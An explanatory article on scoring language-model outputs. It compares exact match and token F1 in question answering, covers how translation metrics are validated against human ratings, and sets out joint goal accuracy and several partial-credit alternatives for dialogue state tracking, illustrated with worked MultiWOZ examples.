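# Exact-match scoring of language-model outputs, and graded similarity scores as an alternative

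## What does exact match measure, and how is a rival score tested?

Exact match (EM) is a rule for scoring a language model's output against a reference answer (also called the gold answer), which the test set's makers consider correct. An output gets 1 if it equals the reference after light text clean-up, and 0 otherwise. The model's score is the mean over all questions. Researchers use EM for factual questions and arithmetic, and a version called joint goal accuracy for systems that track what a user wants during a conversation. EM's weakness is that it gives 0 both to an output with one wrong word and to pure nonsense. A graded score, meaning any score that can fall between 0 and 1 for a single output, can distinguish the two. Whether graded scores also judge outputs better is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how researchers test the scores.

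### The rule, and token F1 beside it

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) set out a version of exact match that later work on question answering still follows. SQuAD is a collection of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia articles, and every answer is a stretch of text from the article. The clean-up step, called normalisation, ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the"; later versions also put everything in lower case and remove extra spaces. Several people answered each question in the development and test sets, so each of those questions has several references, and an output counts as right if it matches any of them.

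The same authors reported a graded score, token F1, alongside exact match. It treats the output and the reference as bags of words. Precision P is the share of output words that occur in the reference, recall R is the share of reference words that occur in the output, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R). If there are several references, the score is the highest F1 among them.

One SQuAD question asks where water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation, and the reference answer is "within a cloud", which normalisation reduces to "within cloud". The output "Within a cloud." scores 1 on both exact match and token F1. "In a cloud" becomes "in cloud", which scores 0 on exact match. One of its two words matches the reference, so precision and recall are both 1/2 and F1 is 0.5. "Inside clouds" is also correct but scores 0 on both. "Not within a cloud" scores 0 on exact match,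 but its precision is 2/3 and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 0.8. This false answer therefore gets a higher token F1 than two of the three correct ones.

People do not score well under exact match either. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored the second human answer to each test-set question against the other human answers, the result was 77.0% by exact match and 86.8% by F1. Most mismatches arose because one person included words that another left out, and few came from real disagreement about the answer. For example, "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough" are not an exact match, but they have an F1 of about 0.67.

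The gap between the two scores can widen as answers get longer. In *Exploring Language Model Generalization in Low-Resource Extractive QA*, Sengupta, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested SQuAD-trained models on specialist texts without further training. BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 81% by exact match and 88% by F1 on SQuAD, where the references average 19 characters. On questions about COVID-19 research, where they average 93 characters, it scored 22% and 42%. On technical-support questions, where they average 157 characters, F1 fell to 9% and exact match to 0, which gives a developer no guidance for improving the model. BERT really was worse on the specialist texts, and its answers there were far too short (29 characters on average for the COVID-19 questions and 18 for technical support), so the drop is not an artefact of scoring.

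### Why it spread, and who still uses it

Exact match takes little computation, is repeatable, and needs no judge. Two laboratories that run it on the same outputs with the same normalisation get the same score. Rajpurkar and colleagues counted ease of marking as one benefit of restricting answers to stretches of text. Sengupta and colleagues call both exact match and F1 strict, and say they remain in use because better measures are hard to build. They add that learned similarity measures exist, but few people who work on this kind of question answering use them.

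Two recent papers use exact match as their main score. *Tiny QA Benchmark++* (Koc, 2025) offers 52 easy English questions that developers can run in about half a second after every change to their software. The build fails if accuracy drops below a threshold such as 0.95. Koc concedes that exact match may penalise correct answers that are worded differently, but prefers it because a quick check should give a plain yes or no. *Profile-Then-Reason* (Enabe, 2026) compares two designs for tool-using agents on six benchmarks with four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

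Enabe's formulas use "exact match" for several different rules. For the trivia questions, an output can match any of several accepted names, so "NYC" and "New York City" both count. For arithmetic, 18.0 equals 18. For multiple choice, software extracts a single letter from the output and compares it with the reference answer. How lenient exact match is depends on the clean-up step and the list of reference answers.

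The results also show that an exact-match score of zero can have more than one explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000 on 50 real Google queries when it used ReAct, a common loop that alternates reasoning and searching. It scored 0.380 on the queries under Enabe's own design, and 0.780 on school arithmetic with ReAct. Enabe attributes ReAct's weakness on factual questions to the model repeatedly reformulating its searches. That may be right, but a model that wrapped correct answers in full sentences would also score zero, and exact-match scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

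### Four kinds of output that get 0

Outputs that fail exact match can still be useful in different ways. Suppose a question asks when and where Martin Luther received his doctorate, and the reference answer is "19 October 1512, Wittenberg". Exact match gives every output in the table a score of 0.

| Kind of output | Example | Token F1 | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but worded differently | 19/10/1512 in Wittenberg | 0.29 | More reference answers, or a judgement of meaning |
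| Correct in some parts only | 19 October 1512, Erfurt | 0.75 | Marks for each part |
| Correct but less specific | 1512, Wittenberg | 0.67 | A scale from general to specific |
| Wrong but close | 18 October 1512, Wittenberg | 0.75 | A measure of distance |

The differently worded answer deserves full marks. It is semantically equivalent to the reference, meaning it is equally correct despite the different wording, so its zero is a scoring error. Token F1 is a poor fix here because removing the slashes turns the date into one unknown word, so the only fully correct answer in the table gets the lowest mark.

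The exact-match score of zero for Erfurt is correct, because the answer as a whole is wrong. Half of it is right, though, and a graded score would record that with partial credit, which is points for an output that is only partly correct. Partial credit requires an answer whose parts can be listed and marked separately.

The answer "1512, Wittenberg" contains nothing false, but it is more general than the reference, and its score should depend on how much more general. Measuring that for names of things, rather than dates, requires a taxonomy, a tree of categories in which "bird" is above "sparrow".

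A date that is one day off is false, so some would give it no credit, while others would score it above a date that is a century off. A distance measure can supply the score, but someone must first decide whether closeness matters for the task. A one-day error may be acceptable to a historian but should not be acceptable in a payroll system. The kinds of error overlap somewhat, since the answer with the wrong day still has the right town, but a score designed for one kind may not help with the others. For example, token F1 gives 0.75 to both the answer with the wrong town and the answer with the wrong day.

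### Testing a score against people

Koc's benchmark includes an attempt to tune a more lenient score based on edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity. To set the passing threshold, Koc treated exact-match verdicts as the truth and searched for the similarity that best reproduced them. A threshold of 0.95 gave perfect agreement. This was almost inevitable, because tuning a lenient score to agree with exact match turns it back into exact match. Testing whether the leniency is justified requires an independent standard, which in practice means people's ratings of the same outputs.

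Machine translation researchers have long tested automatic scores against human ratings, because a sentence has many good translations and exact match was never much use to them. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run these comparisons, which the field calls meta-evaluation, every year since 2007. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general form, in which each output of each system has a human rating and an automatic score, and a function turns all these pairs into one number that is larger when the two agree better. The function should measure something interpretable, tell good scoring methods from bad ones, and give a stable ranking.

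Raters judge translations in different ways. At WMT 2019, they used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how adequate a translation was compared with a source or reference sentence. The organisers used control items to exclude careless raters, and standardised each remaining rater's marks because some people mark more harshly than others. In later years, professional translators marked individual errors, which were added up to give a score. In a third format, raters compare two translations side by side. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), three annotators judged each pair, and each decided whether the first translation was better, the second was better, or the two were equal.

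When two annotators give different verdicts, no score can match both, so disagreement between annotators limits how well any score can match their verdicts. Raw agreement overstates this limit because some of the agreement is due to chance, which Cohen's kappa corrects for. If annotators agree on a share p of cases and would agree on a share c by chance, kappa is (p − c)/(1 − c). For *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), annotators judged how literal French translations were and agreed in 74.6% of cases. Kappa was only 0.53, which implies that they would have agreed in about 46% of cases by chance.

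Human performance is not a firm ceiling for automatic scores. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) ranked human annotators alongside automatic scores and found that the best scores often ranked level with the humans or higher. Once a score agrees with the raters as well as another rater would, further gains may reflect only the habits of those particular raters, so the result does not show that software understands translation better than translators do.

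### Correlation, for single outputs and for systems

Researchers usually summarize how closely a score rises and falls with people's ratings as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1. Pearson's coefficient is the covariance of ratings and scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it is highest when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's coefficient is Pearson's applied to ranks. Kendall's τ counts the pairs of outputs whose order is the same under the ratings and the score (C) and the pairs whose order is reversed (D). In its simplest form, it is C − D divided by the total number of pairs. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) points out that a score with a noisy but linear relationship to the ratings does better on Pearson, while a score that orders the outputs perfectly but has a curved relationship to the ratings does better on Kendall.

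One can compute any of these on single outputs, or first average over each system's outputs and then compare the averages. The results can conflict. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie et al., 2025) reports that large language models did well as judges of whole systems, but older scores that compare a translation with a reference beat them on single segments. This can happen because errors on single outputs cancel out in the average. Exact match could reject one in five correct answers from every model and still rank the models correctly, but it would mislead anyone who used it to decide which particular answers to trust. If one model were wordier than the rest, the errors would no longer cancel, and the ranking would be less accurate too.

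### Two lessons from machine translation

A few very bad systems can make almost any score appear to agree well with human ratings. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) show this in *Tangled up in BLEU*, using WMT 2019 data on 22 English-to-German systems. YiSi-2, a score that compares a translation with the source sentence and uses no reference, had a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with human ratings. When the two systems that were much worse than the others were removed, the correlation fell to −0.01. YiSi-2 had given the worst system a low score, but its scores for the remaining 20 had almost no linear relationship to the human ratings. Removing outliers also lowered the correlation for BLEU, the traditional count of word sequences shared with a reference, from 0.97 to 0.81 on the same data and from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh.

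Outliers can also lower a score's correlation with human ratings. In the Gujarati-to-English data, BLEU's correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.97 once Mathur and colleagues removed one system. They therefore advise against quietly dropping inconvenient points and offer a fixed rule based only on the human ratings. The rule removes any system whose distance from the median rating, divided by 1.483 times the median of all such distances, exceeds 2.5. They also recommend plotting scores against ratings, since very different patterns can have the same correlation coefficient. Outliers can distort trials in question answering too. If a trial of a new score includes a few blank or garbled outputs, nearly every score will rank them at the bottom and have a high correlation as a result.

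Ties in human ratings cause a different problem. In the WMT 2022 data for English to German, Deutsch and colleagues found that human ratings were equal in 53% of pairs of translations of the same sentence, mostly because neither translation contained an error. They show how common formulas handle ties with a small example in which people rate six outputs 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2. One score gives 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 and is wrong about only one of the 15 pairs. Another gives 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and is wrong about the six pairs that people rated equal. Yet τ_b, the most common variant of Kendall's coefficient, is 0.78 for the first score and 0.77 for the second, and three variants that WMT has used give the second a perfect 1.

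Real rankings change just as much. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts GPT-4 for a quality mark and often gives equal marks, came first of 18 under τ_b and fifteenth under a variant that counts each such tie as an error. Deutsch and colleagues instead propose pairwise accuracy, the share of all pairs, ties included, on which the score and people agree. For scores that rarely produce exact ties, they search for the margin below which two values should count as equal. GEMBA-GPT-4 came sixth under this procedure. One weakness is that the best margin is chosen using the test data itself, and it did not transfer well between two years of Chinese-to-English data. Even the best score agreed with people on only 60.5% of pairs, compared with 53.4% for a dummy score that gave every translation the same mark.

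Exact match produces mostly ties, since any two outputs that score 0 are tied, however different they are. If all outputs for a question score 0, the correlation within that question is undefined because the formula divides by zero, and in practice evaluators leave such questions out of the average. The average for exact match then covers only the questions on which at least one output matched. Deutsch and colleagues saw this effect with MaTESe, another score that often produces ties. It seemed to beat a competitor on τ_b, 0.281 to 0.270, but when they compared both on the same 773 segments, the competitor led 0.296 to 0.281.

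The choice of outputs affects which score does best, even without outliers or ties. Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, split human ratings of translations into adequacy (whether the meaning is right) and fluency (whether the text reads naturally). Whichever varies more across the systems in the pool dominates the overall human ranking, and scores sensitive to it do best. They measure the balance as the variance of adequacy divided by the sum of the two variances, and reweight the systems to set it to a chosen value. Something similar should hold for the four kinds of near-correct output. A score that handles differences in wording will do well on a pool full of rephrased answers, and one that counts parts will do well on a pool full of half-complete records, even if neither is better in general.

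### What a finer scale adds by itself

Comparing exact match with a graded score has another problem, which five outputs are enough to show. The graded score in the table is invented and deliberately not very good.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded score | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

Exact match makes no mistake here by its own rule, because E is the only fully correct output and the only one that scores 1. The mean exact-match score is 0.2 and the mean human rating is 0.5. The products of the deviations from these means add up to 0.5, and the squared deviations add up to 0.625 for the human ratings and 0.8 for exact match. Pearson's coefficient is therefore 0.5/√(0.625 × 0.8), or about 0.71, and Spearman's is the same. Both fall about 0.29 short of 1 because exact match has only two possible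 scores, while the raters had five.

The graded score wrongly ranks A above B, and it ranks the flawed output D above the perfect output E. Its Pearson correlation is 0.80, and anyone who read only the Pearson coefficients would pick it over exact match, even though it fails to separate a perfect output from a flawed one, which is the purpose of exact match. Exact match is slightly ahead under τ_b, at 0.63 to 0.60. The graded score is well ahead under pairwise accuracy, agreeing with people on 8 of the 10 pairs, compared with 4 for exact match.

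A finer scale is needed for some purposes. A developer who wants to know whether a model is getting closer to the right answer needs the intermediate scores. But part of any gain in correlation can come from the scale alone, and a simple control shows how much. Cutting the graded score down to two marks, so that only its top output gets a 1, lowers its correlation with the same human ratings from 0.80 to 0.35, half that of exact match. An evaluator can also ask the raters only whether each output is right. If they accept only E, exact match agrees with them perfectly and the two-mark graded score is wrong about both D and E.

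## Why does joint goal accuracy fail dialogues that are mostly right?

Dialogue state tracking is the task of keeping an up-to-date record of what a user wants during a conversation. This record, called the dialogue state, stores each request as a slot with a value. If a user tells a booking assistant, "I'm looking for a cheap hotel in the centre", the state contains hotel price = cheap and hotel area = centre. If the user then adds, "Three nights from Friday, please", the state keeps those pairs and gains hotel stay = 3 and hotel day = Friday. The assistant uses the state to choose its next step (Jacqmin, Rojas-Barahona and Favre, 2022, in the survey *Do you follow me?*), such as querying a database or asking for a missing detail.

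Researchers mostly test trackers on two collections of labelled dialogues. MultiWOZ, released in 2018, has over ten thousand written conversations in which one person played a tourist and another a travel clerk. Crowdworkers then labelled the state at each turn. Tests on MultiWOZ usually cover 30 slots for hotels, restaurants, attractions, trains and taxis. For the Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, two programs generated outlines of conversations along with the state labels, and people then reworded the outlines. This dataset has 214 slots, and 77% of its test dialogues involve a service absent from the training data.

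Joint goal accuracy (JGA) is the share of turns at which the whole predicted state equals the reference state. If B_t is the reference state after turn t, B′_t is the predicted state, and the test set has N turns, then

JGA = (1/N) Σ 1[B′_t = B_t],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two sets of slot-value pairs are identical and as 0 otherwise. One missing pair, one extra pair or one wrong value is enough to fail the turn.

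Jacqmin and colleagues trace joint goal accuracy (JGA) to the first Dialog State Tracking Challenge, a 2013 competition, but later papers usually cite the second. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) reports that nine teams entered 31 trackers for a telephone service that helped callers find restaurants. The organisers computed 815 scores for each tracker and recommended nine, including accuracy on "joint goal constraints", the share of turns at which the tracker's top guess was right for area, food, price range and restaurant name together. The best entry scored 0.784 on this measure. Henderson and colleagues considered accuracy particularly important for assistants that act only on the tracker's top guess. Most of the other scores fell out of use. *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking* (Kim,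 Yoon and colleagues, 2022) lists 20 later methods. All 20 report JGA, and only seven add a score for single slots.

### Every slot has to be right at once

Suppose a state has ten slots and a tracker gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others. It gets all ten right with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so it fails roughly a quarter of its turns. To pass 90% of turns, it would need to be about 99% accurate on each slot.

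Kim and colleagues ran SOM-DST, a 2020 tracker that decides at each turn which slots to overwrite, on the MultiWOZ test set. It got 97.35% of the slots right, counting those it correctly left empty. If errors were independent across the 30 slots, JGA would be 0.9735³⁰, or about 45%. The actual figure was 52.4%, because wrong slots tend to occur in the same turns. The tracker averaged about 0.8 wrong slots per turn, and 47.6% of turns failed, so a failed state had about 1.7 wrong slots on average. JGA gives such a state the same 0 as one with every value wrong.

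### An early error fails the later turns too

Because the state accumulates, an error stays in it until the tracker corrects it. In a six-turn dialogue, a single uncorrected error lowers JGA to 83% if it occurs in the last turn and to 0% if it occurs in the first. If a tracker has a 10% chance of making a new error at each turn and never corrects one, its expected JGA over six turns is only 70%, even though it handles 90% of messages properly. It has a 53% chance of ending with the right state.

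Kim and colleagues found that SOM-DST ended 642 of the 999 MultiWOZ test dialogues (64%) in a wrong state, and that the first wrong state in those dialogues mostly came near the beginning. Even if the risk of a wrong state were the same at every turn, more first wrong states would come early than late, because a dialogue can have only one. The early failures therefore don't show that opening messages are especially hard to understand.

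Only 59 of the 642 dialogues had a right state again after the first failure, and some of those recoveries were luck. In one, a user asked for a "nice" restaurant and the tracker filled in "expensive", which was not in the reference. Two turns later the user asked for an expensive restaurant, so the two states matched. At the next turn the tracker recorded the booking day as Sunday instead of Saturday, and the state stayed wrong until the end.

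*Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (Dey, Kummara and Desarkar, 2022) reports a run of SOM-DST in which 3,456 of 7,368 turns failed. In 2,172 of the failed turns (63%), the tracker had handled the new information correctly and the mismatch came from an earlier turn.

Those zeros still correctly indicate that the recorded state is wrong. If the record has the wrong day, the assistant will book the wrong day, even if the tracker interprets the next five messages correctly. But JGA doesn't show how often the tracker misinterprets a message, which a developer needs to know to improve the tracker.

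Joint goal accuracy can also overstate how well a tracker performs. Some trackers rebuild the whole state from the full conversation at every turn, so they can correct an earlier error and pass the later turns. Coca, Tseng and colleagues (2025) point out in *PyTOD* that the error would have changed the course of a real conversation. Test dialogues are fixed transcripts, so the clerk's next reply is the same whatever the tracker wrote. The paper therefore also reports a stricter score that gives no credit for a turn after an earlier failure in the same task.

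### Some of the references are wrong

A tracker can also fail a turn because of an error in the reference. Writing out a full state after every message is tedious, and the MultiWOZ labels are often wrong or inconsistent. *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (Su, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes four corrected versions. Version 2.1 changed more than 32% of the state labels. Version 2.4 started from 2.1 and revised the labels of more than 41% of turns in the validation and test sets.

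If the test set had a proportional share of those revisions, a tracker that reproduced every version 2.4 label would score below 59% on version 2.1. The best tracker in Jacqmin and colleagues' survey scored 61% on version 2.1. It probably reached that score partly by learning the annotators' habits, since the training labels have the same kinds of error.

Su and colleagues' own tracker scored 58.2% on version 2.1 and 77.3% on version 2.4. The 2.4 corrections did not change the training labels, so nearly all of this 19-point gain must come from scoring against corrected labels. Other trackers gained less, and some changed rank. TripPy, which copies values from the conversation, led SOM-DST by 55.3% to 51.2% on version 2.1 but trailed it by 59.6% to 66.8% on version 2.4. Label errors can therefore change which tracker appears better.

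Automatic labelling does not prevent label errors. PyTOD is a tracker that runs short Python statements written by a language model to produce the state. Coca and colleagues examined 173 of its errors on seven services from Schema-Guided Dialogue and found that 45 (26%) were errors in the labels. In one case, the user said "Today at 2 in the afternoon" and the label contained the time but no date. The researchers chose mainly services on which PyTOD did badly, so the sample was not random. But the share of label errors was highest, at 15 out of 21, for the service on which PyTOD did best (92.5% JGA), as one would expect when a tracker makes few errors of its own.

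### The Cityroomz dialogue

The three causes combine in one MultiWOZ dialogue that Dey and colleagues analyse, again with SOM-DST as the tracker. The table lists what each turn added to the reference state and to the predicted state.

| Turn | What the user does | Added to the reference | Added by the tracker | Whole state right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Mentions a trip to Cambridge and its attractions | Nothing | Nothing | Yes |
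| 1 | Asks for a hotel called Cityroomz | Hotel name | Hotel name | Yes |
| 2 | Asks for a room for 4 people for 2 nights from Wednesday | Hotel people, stay and day; hotel area = centre; hotel stars = 0 | Hotel people, stay and day | No |
| 3 | Asks for an attraction in the centre | Attraction area | Attraction area | No |
| 4 | Accepts the clerk's suggestion of All Saints Church | Nothing | Attraction name = all saints church | No |
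| 5 | Says goodbye | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The tracker passed 2 of 6 turns, for a joint goal accuracy (JGA) of 33%, while more lenient scores for the same dialogue range from 46% to 94%. The tracker made no new mistakes at turns 3 and 5. Its final state contained five of the seven pairs in the reference and one pair not in the reference.

The reference records that the hotel is central and has no stars. The clerk mentioned both facts when describing Cityroomz, but the user never asked for either. The reference also omits All Saints Church, although the clerk suggested it at turn 4 and the user replied "That sounds perfect". Dey and colleagues count both as inconsistent labelling, and call the tracker's prediction of the church rational.

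The score depends heavily on the reference labels. The same output would pass 4 of the 6 turns if the reference left out the hotel's area and stars, and all 6 if the reference also included the church. Adding the church alone would not change the score, because the mismatch from turn 2 already fails turns 4 and 5. The tracker also had everything the user had specified for the booking: the hotel, the day, the number of people and the length of stay.

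In another example, from Kim and colleagues, a user asks about the price range and type of the hotel Archway House, and the clerk replies that it is a moderately priced guesthouse. The reference gains the price range but not the type. SOM-DST added neither, so it failed the last turn.

### When a language model writes the values

In the 2014 challenge, trackers chose values from a list of five areas, 91 kinds of food, three price ranges and 113 restaurant names, so a correct choice was also spelled correctly. Many current trackers are language models that write the state as ordinary text. *Know Your Mistakes* (2025) describes the usual method, in which the model learns to generate the list of slot-value pairs piece by piece. Such a model can produce values that nobody listed in advance, but it can also write a correct value in a form that differs from the reference. Jacqmin and colleagues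 give the example of "high-end" for "expensive".

A difference in wording can fail many turns of a dialogue, but only one answer in question answering. If the model spells a hotel's name differently from the reference, that spelling stays in the dialogue state, so it can fail every turn from the user's first mention of the hotel onward.

Coca and colleagues had to deal with this problem before they could use JGA to evaluate PyTOD. The state labels in Schema-Guided Dialogue store times and dates in the words of the conversation, such as "half past 11 in the morning". But when a user accepts a suggestion, PyTOD copies the value from the database result, where the same time is "11:30". Coca and colleagues therefore added the canonical form to the reference, so that either version counts as correct. This took little work because other annotations in the dataset already linked each phrase to its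 canonical form. The fix is the same as SQuAD's practice of accepting any of several reference answers, and it covers only the variants listed.

Speech makes spelling even less reliable, because a tracker may have to write a name it has only heard. *AVERT* (2026), a paper on spoken dialogues, accepts a name if its edit similarity to the reference is at least 0.90, and requires all other values to be identical. A short name can still fail because of one wrong letter. "Cityrooms" differs from "cityroomz" by one letter in nine, which gives a similarity of 0.89. The longer "all saints church" would pass with one wrong letter but not with two.

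A language model can also decide which values mean the same thing. *BALAR* (2026) applies JGA to an agent that questions patients, and GPT-5-nano judges whether the agent's values are equivalent to the reference values. After 25 questions, JGA was 0.28 across 93 cases. Differences in wording should explain little of that low score because the judge matches values by meaning, but the agent still had to get every item in a case right.

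### Why recent papers still report it

JGA remains the main score in work from 2025 and 2026, partly because it allows comparison with earlier results. *Beyond More Context* (Lin, 2025) makes it the primary metric for this reason, and also because good trackers often all score close to the maximum on average goal accuracy, the share of the reference's filled slots that a tracker gets right. JGA still shows differences between trackers. Lin's best system reached 89.4% on MultiWOZ 2.4 and 92.0% on Schema-Guided Dialogue, compared with 83.2% and 84.8% for GPT-4o.

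Comparisons between papers are less reliable than this suggests. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) also uses JGA but reports 57.8% for GPT-4o. It uses the older 2.1 labels and scores each domain separately, then averages the results. A reader who saw only the two JGA figures might conclude that one team had used the model badly.

Research on spoken dialogue also still uses joint goal accuracy (JGA). *Joint Speech and Text Training for LLM-Based End-to-End Spoken Dialogue State Tracking* (2025) reports JGA for Google's Gemma 3 models, the largest of which reached 43.0% on a set of spoken dialogues. The paper also measures errors in slot names and place names, because JGA alone could not show why one model beat another.

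Other authors want the measure to be strict. Su and colleagues describe JGA as a rigorous measure of whether the full state is right, and also report accuracy on single slots. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) uses a similar rule to test whether models keep to a user's instructions in long conversations. A response counts only if it completes the current task and respects what the user said earlier. The paper calls this a "conservative deployment metric", since a response that does only one of the two still fails the user.

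Dey and colleagues propose a more lenient replacement for JGA, but they say JGA works well when the labels contain no errors and the only aim is to predict the full state correctly. MultiWOZ 2.1, the dataset on which they tested their own score, contains labeling errors.

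## Do partial-credit scores for dialogue states agree better with people?

Several scores give a tracker credit for the parts of a dialogue state that it gets right. Only one of them, flexible goal accuracy, seems to have a published test against people's ratings. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.37, barely higher than the 0.33 for joint goal accuracy (JGA). Arguments for the other scores rely on arithmetic and worked examples. These expose faults in JGA, but every replacement has faults too.

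### Scores that count slots

Kim and colleagues give a small example on which most of the scores differ. The reference state holds restaurant area = centre, food = Indian and people = 2. Tracker A predicts restaurant area = centre, food = Chinese and attraction area = centre. One slot is correct (C), one is missed (M) because the tracker left the number of people empty, one is wrong (W) because the two kinds of food differ, and one is overshot (O) because the reference has no attraction area. These four labels come from *Granular Change Accuracy* (Aksu and Chen, 2024), and the formulas below use them in place of each paper's own symbols. Tracker B makes the same predictions plus two more overshot slots, so its O is 3, but JGA gives both trackers 0.

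Slot accuracy is the share of all T slots in the dataset on which the tracker and the reference agree:

Slot accuracy = (T − M − W − O)/T.

With MultiWOZ's 30 slots, tracker A has a slot accuracy of 90% and tracker B 83%, mostly because they get credit for leaving empty slots empty. Dey and colleagues calculate that a tracker that never records anything scores about 81% on MultiWOZ 2.1, so the range that matters is 81% to 100%. Having more slots inflates the score further. *Cross-lingual Intermediate Fine-tuning improves Dialogue State Tracking* (2021) describes a version of the data with 135 slots, of which about five are filled at a time. A tracker that gets three of those five right and two wrong still scores 133/135, or 98.5%, and the paper leaves slot accuracy out of its MultiWOZ results for that reason. Su and colleagues still report it beside JGA in 2026.

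Average goal accuracy counts only the slots that the reference fills, and averages over the turns at which there are any:

Average goal accuracy = C/(C + M + W).

*Schema-Guided Dialogue State Tracking Task at DSTC8* (2020) reports on a competition that used this score. The organisers wanted to stop trackers from scoring well by predicting an empty value for every slot. But the formula doesn't include O, so invented slots don't lower the score. Trackers A and B both score 33%, and B would still score 33% if it filled every slot the user never mentioned.

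Kim and colleagues proposed relative slot accuracy to close that gap. Its denominator is every slot that either side has filled:

Relative slot accuracy = C/(C + M + W + O).

Under relative slot accuracy, tracker A scores 25% and tracker B 17%. The score also rises as a tracker gets more slots right. In one MultiWOZ dialogue, SOM-DST failed all ten turns under JGA because it first mistook an attraction called Nusha for a restaurant and then dropped it. From the fifth to the seventh turn, it got two of three slots right, then three of four, then four of five. Its relative slot accuracy rose from 67% to 80%, while its slot accuracy stayed at 96.7%. The main flaw is the convention that a turn scores 0 when both the predicted and correct states are empty. Even a perfect tracker cannot reach 100% on a dialogue where the user starts by just saying hello, because it gets no credit for correctly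 recording nothing.

Slot-level F1 is token F1 with slot-value pairs in place of words. A wrong value counts twice, as one pair too many and one too few:

Slot F1 = 2C/(2C + M + 2W + O).

Tracker A scores 33% and tracker B 25%. In *Confidence Estimation for LLM-Based Dialogue State Tracking*, Sun, Dey and colleagues (2024) report slot F1 beside JGA because JGA penalizes trackers too heavily. Suvodip Dey, one of the paper's authors, had proposed flexible goal accuracy two years earlier. Slot F1 shares a weakness with the other slot-based scores, which count the same slot repeatedly because the state accumulates. A hotel name that the tracker gets right at the second turn earns credit again at every later turn, and a wrong name lowers the score again each time.

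### Flexible goal accuracy forgives old mistakes

Dey and colleagues kept the turn as the unit and changed what happens after an error. A turn scores 1 if the whole state is right. It scores 0 if the tracker made a new mistake at that turn. If the tracker handled the turn correctly but the state still contains an older mistake, the turn scores

1 − e^(−λx),

where x is the number of turns since the last new mistake and λ is a decay parameter that sets how fast the score forgives. With λ = 0.5, the first turn after a mistake earns 0.39, the second 0.63 and the sixth 0.95. With λ = 0 the score is JGA, and as λ grows it approaches the share of turns that the tracker handled correctly.

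The procedure counts a turn as correct if every new pair in the reference appears in the predicted state and every new pair in the prediction appears in the reference state. If it compared only the two sets of new pairs, a tracker would get no credit for correcting an earlier error.

Whoever uses the score has to choose λ, and Dey and colleagues offer the formula λ = −ln(1 − p)/t, where t is the number of turns after which the score should have recovered a share p of the loss from a mistake. A 95% recovery after six turns gives λ = 0.499. They also suggest that train and taxi bookings may need a stricter setting than questions about attractions, so they report results for four values of λ. A deeper objection is that, with λ = 0.499, the score rises to 0.95 after six turns even though the record is still just as wrong.

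A turn with five correct new slots and one mistake still scores 0, and a turn in which the user only says thank you can get a nearly perfect score.

### Granular change accuracy counts each change once

Aksu and Chen count C, M, W and O only when a value changes, and sum the counts over the whole dialogue. Value precision is C/(C + W + O) and value recall is C/(C + W + M). Label precision and label recall use C + W as the numerator instead, which gives credit for detecting that the user mentioned a slot, even if the value is wrong. Granular change accuracy is the weighted harmonic mean of all four, with a weight of 0.9 on each value measure and 0.1 on each label measure.

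In one MultiWOZ dialogue, a tracker got one of four slots right, and flexible goal accuracy gave it 48.8%. In another, the prediction was right on three of five slots but scored only 34.8%. The weaker prediction scored higher because its one correct slot came first and its mistakes came late in the dialogue. Granular change accuracy reverses the order, giving the first dialogue 31.4% and the second 75%.

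Aksu and Chen also constructed a six-turn dialogue in which the user fills one slot at the start and another at the end. A tracker that gets only the opening slot right has a JGA of 83%, and one that gets only the closing slot right has a JGA of 0. Granular change accuracy gives both 52.4%. Whether equal scores are fairer depends on the use, since an early error can do more damage in a real conversation than a late one.

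Aksu and Chen acknowledge that the score gives no partial credit for a value that is nearly right. The published procedure also checks only for new or changed pairs, so it misses the loss when a tracker later drops a correct pair, unless the software stores the drop as a change to "none".

### Fuzzy matching of values

All the scores so far need a rule for when two values are equal. Schema-Guided Dialogue divides its slots into two groups. Slots such as the number of people have a fixed list of values, and the tracker must pick the right one. Dates, times and film titles have no such list, so the scoring code gives them a similarity score between 0 and 1. Both average goal accuracy and JGA can therefore include partial credit.

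The code sorts the words of each value alphabetically and measures how many characters the two values share in order, so "Hotel Gonville" equals "Gonville Hotel". But similar spelling is a poor guide to similar meaning. "Saturday" and "Sunday" have 14 letters between them and share five in order, for a similarity of 2 × 5/14, or 0.71. "Half past 11 in the morning" and "11:30" get only 0.19, although they refer to the same time.

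Partial credit for a value also accumulates across turns. *Unsupervised Slot Schema Induction for Task-oriented Dialog* (2022) gives the example of a tracker that writes "10" for a train leaving at "10:00". The tracker earns part of a point at that turn and again at the next, even if it gets nothing right in the second turn.

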